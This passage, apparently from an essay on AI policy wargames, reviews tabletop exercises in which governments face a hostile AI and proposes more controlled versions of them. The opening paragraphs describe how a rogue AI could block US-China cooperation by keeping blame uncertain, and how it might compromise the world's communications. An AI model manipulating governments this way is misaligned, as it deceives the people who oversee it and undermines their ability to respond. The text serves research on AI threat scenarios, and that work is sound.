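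A hostile AI could exploit this without persuading anyone of a particular lie. Suppose that the United States gains 10 points from working closely with China if an AI is responsible, but loses 20 if China is. The United States should cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that an AI is responsible. The AI can therefore prevent cooperation by leaving the United States thinking there is a little more than a one-third chance that China did it. In the exercise, the organisers removed this doubt at the start of the second turn, but real governments might have to act before it was resolved.

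Once they knew that an AI was responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a private channel to China in place before any crisis, because arranging cooperation within days would be difficult. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the world's communications, so the allies might not be able to trust messages from one another. The players also feared that China or other states would take advantage of the crisis, so they asked for ways to deter them, even while seeking China's help.

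The agreement among such different groups is some evidence that officials would at least consider working with a rival. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while most of the third were junior analysts. But nobody played China, so the players could call cooperation vital without hearing what China would demand in return or deciding whether to trust its promises. The exercises tested whether Americans would want an alliance, but they didn't test whether the two countries could form or keep one.

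In another RAND scenario, the AI had not yet attacked, and players' choices depended on which threat they feared more. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which China launched a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and an American company then claimed to have built it first. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Members of the same government disagreed about whether AI or China was the main threat, although game theorists usually treat a government as one player with one set of payoffs.

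*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. They thought international cooperation was necessary but found negotiations too slow during the crisis. They also spent time discussing whether they were in a national emergency, because they had no agreed criteria for one.

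The officials also had reason to hesitate because their own government had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. These exercises had no rogue AI, but a government might be slow to join an alliance against one for the same reasons if it had supported the AI's developer.

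### What a controlled version would vary

The two AI Futures results would be weak evidence even if the exercises had differed in only one way. If the humans had an even chance of winning each exercise, they would win the first and lose the second a quarter of the time. RAND has begun to run some scenarios more times. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises, with 119 participants, on the misuse of AI to create biological threats. Repeating a scenario shows how much groups vary, but it doesn't show what would have happened under different rules.

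The players are also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Someone who attends an exercise about dangerous AI expects the AI to be dangerous, whereas a real government might doubt it for months. Players lose nothing if they give up their country's lead. Most have only an outsider's knowledge of some of the countries they represent. In Intelligence Rising, players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but 28 of the games took place in Britain or the United States and none in China (eight were fully remote). The facilitators doubt that confident role-playing is accurate.

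Outcomes also vary with the referee. Intelligence Rising's facilitators differed in how they judged whether an advanced AI was safe. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played both an AI Futures exercise and a shorter game wished the outcomes had depended less on the game master's hurried decisions. The same player thought the shorter game, which lasted an hour and a half instead of more than six hours, was about as informative. If so, organisers could run several short games with the effort that one long game takes.

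Organisers could separate the two explanations for China's failure by running four versions of the pause exercise, varying whether the United States or China proposes the pause and whether the American players receive evidence of a high or a low risk from AI. Ten runs of each version would require 40 sessions, nearly as many as Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran in four years. Even then, organisers would probably detect only a large difference, such as humans winning 80% of the games in which the American players received evidence of a high risk and 40% of the others.

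Other versions could change only the strength of inspections or only the division of power after the pause. In some runs, the AI would be harmless, and the players would not know which kind they faced. This would show whether they can recognise a common threat or unite because they expect one. Two referees could judge each written move separately, without knowing which version the players were in. Organisers could pay players according to their own country's result, and pay them nothing if the AI won, so that giving up a lead would cost them money.

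In future runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues may let players identify the attacker quickly. If they did this for a randomly chosen half of the groups, they could measure how much less groups cooperate when they are unsure who the attacker is. They would also need people to play China, so that China could refuse to cooperate.

Language models could help researchers choose which versions of an exercise are worth testing with people. The original design for *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, called for 3,840 games: 20 repetitions of each combination of eight models, four conditions, three languages and two arrangements of roles. But the researchers had no results from people playing the same game, so they could not tell whether people would respond to the conditions in the same way. O'Neill and colleagues had people and models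 play their conquest game from the same 82 starting positions, so the two could be compared. Researchers could do the same in an exercise with a hostile AI, with models playing every version and people playing a random sample.
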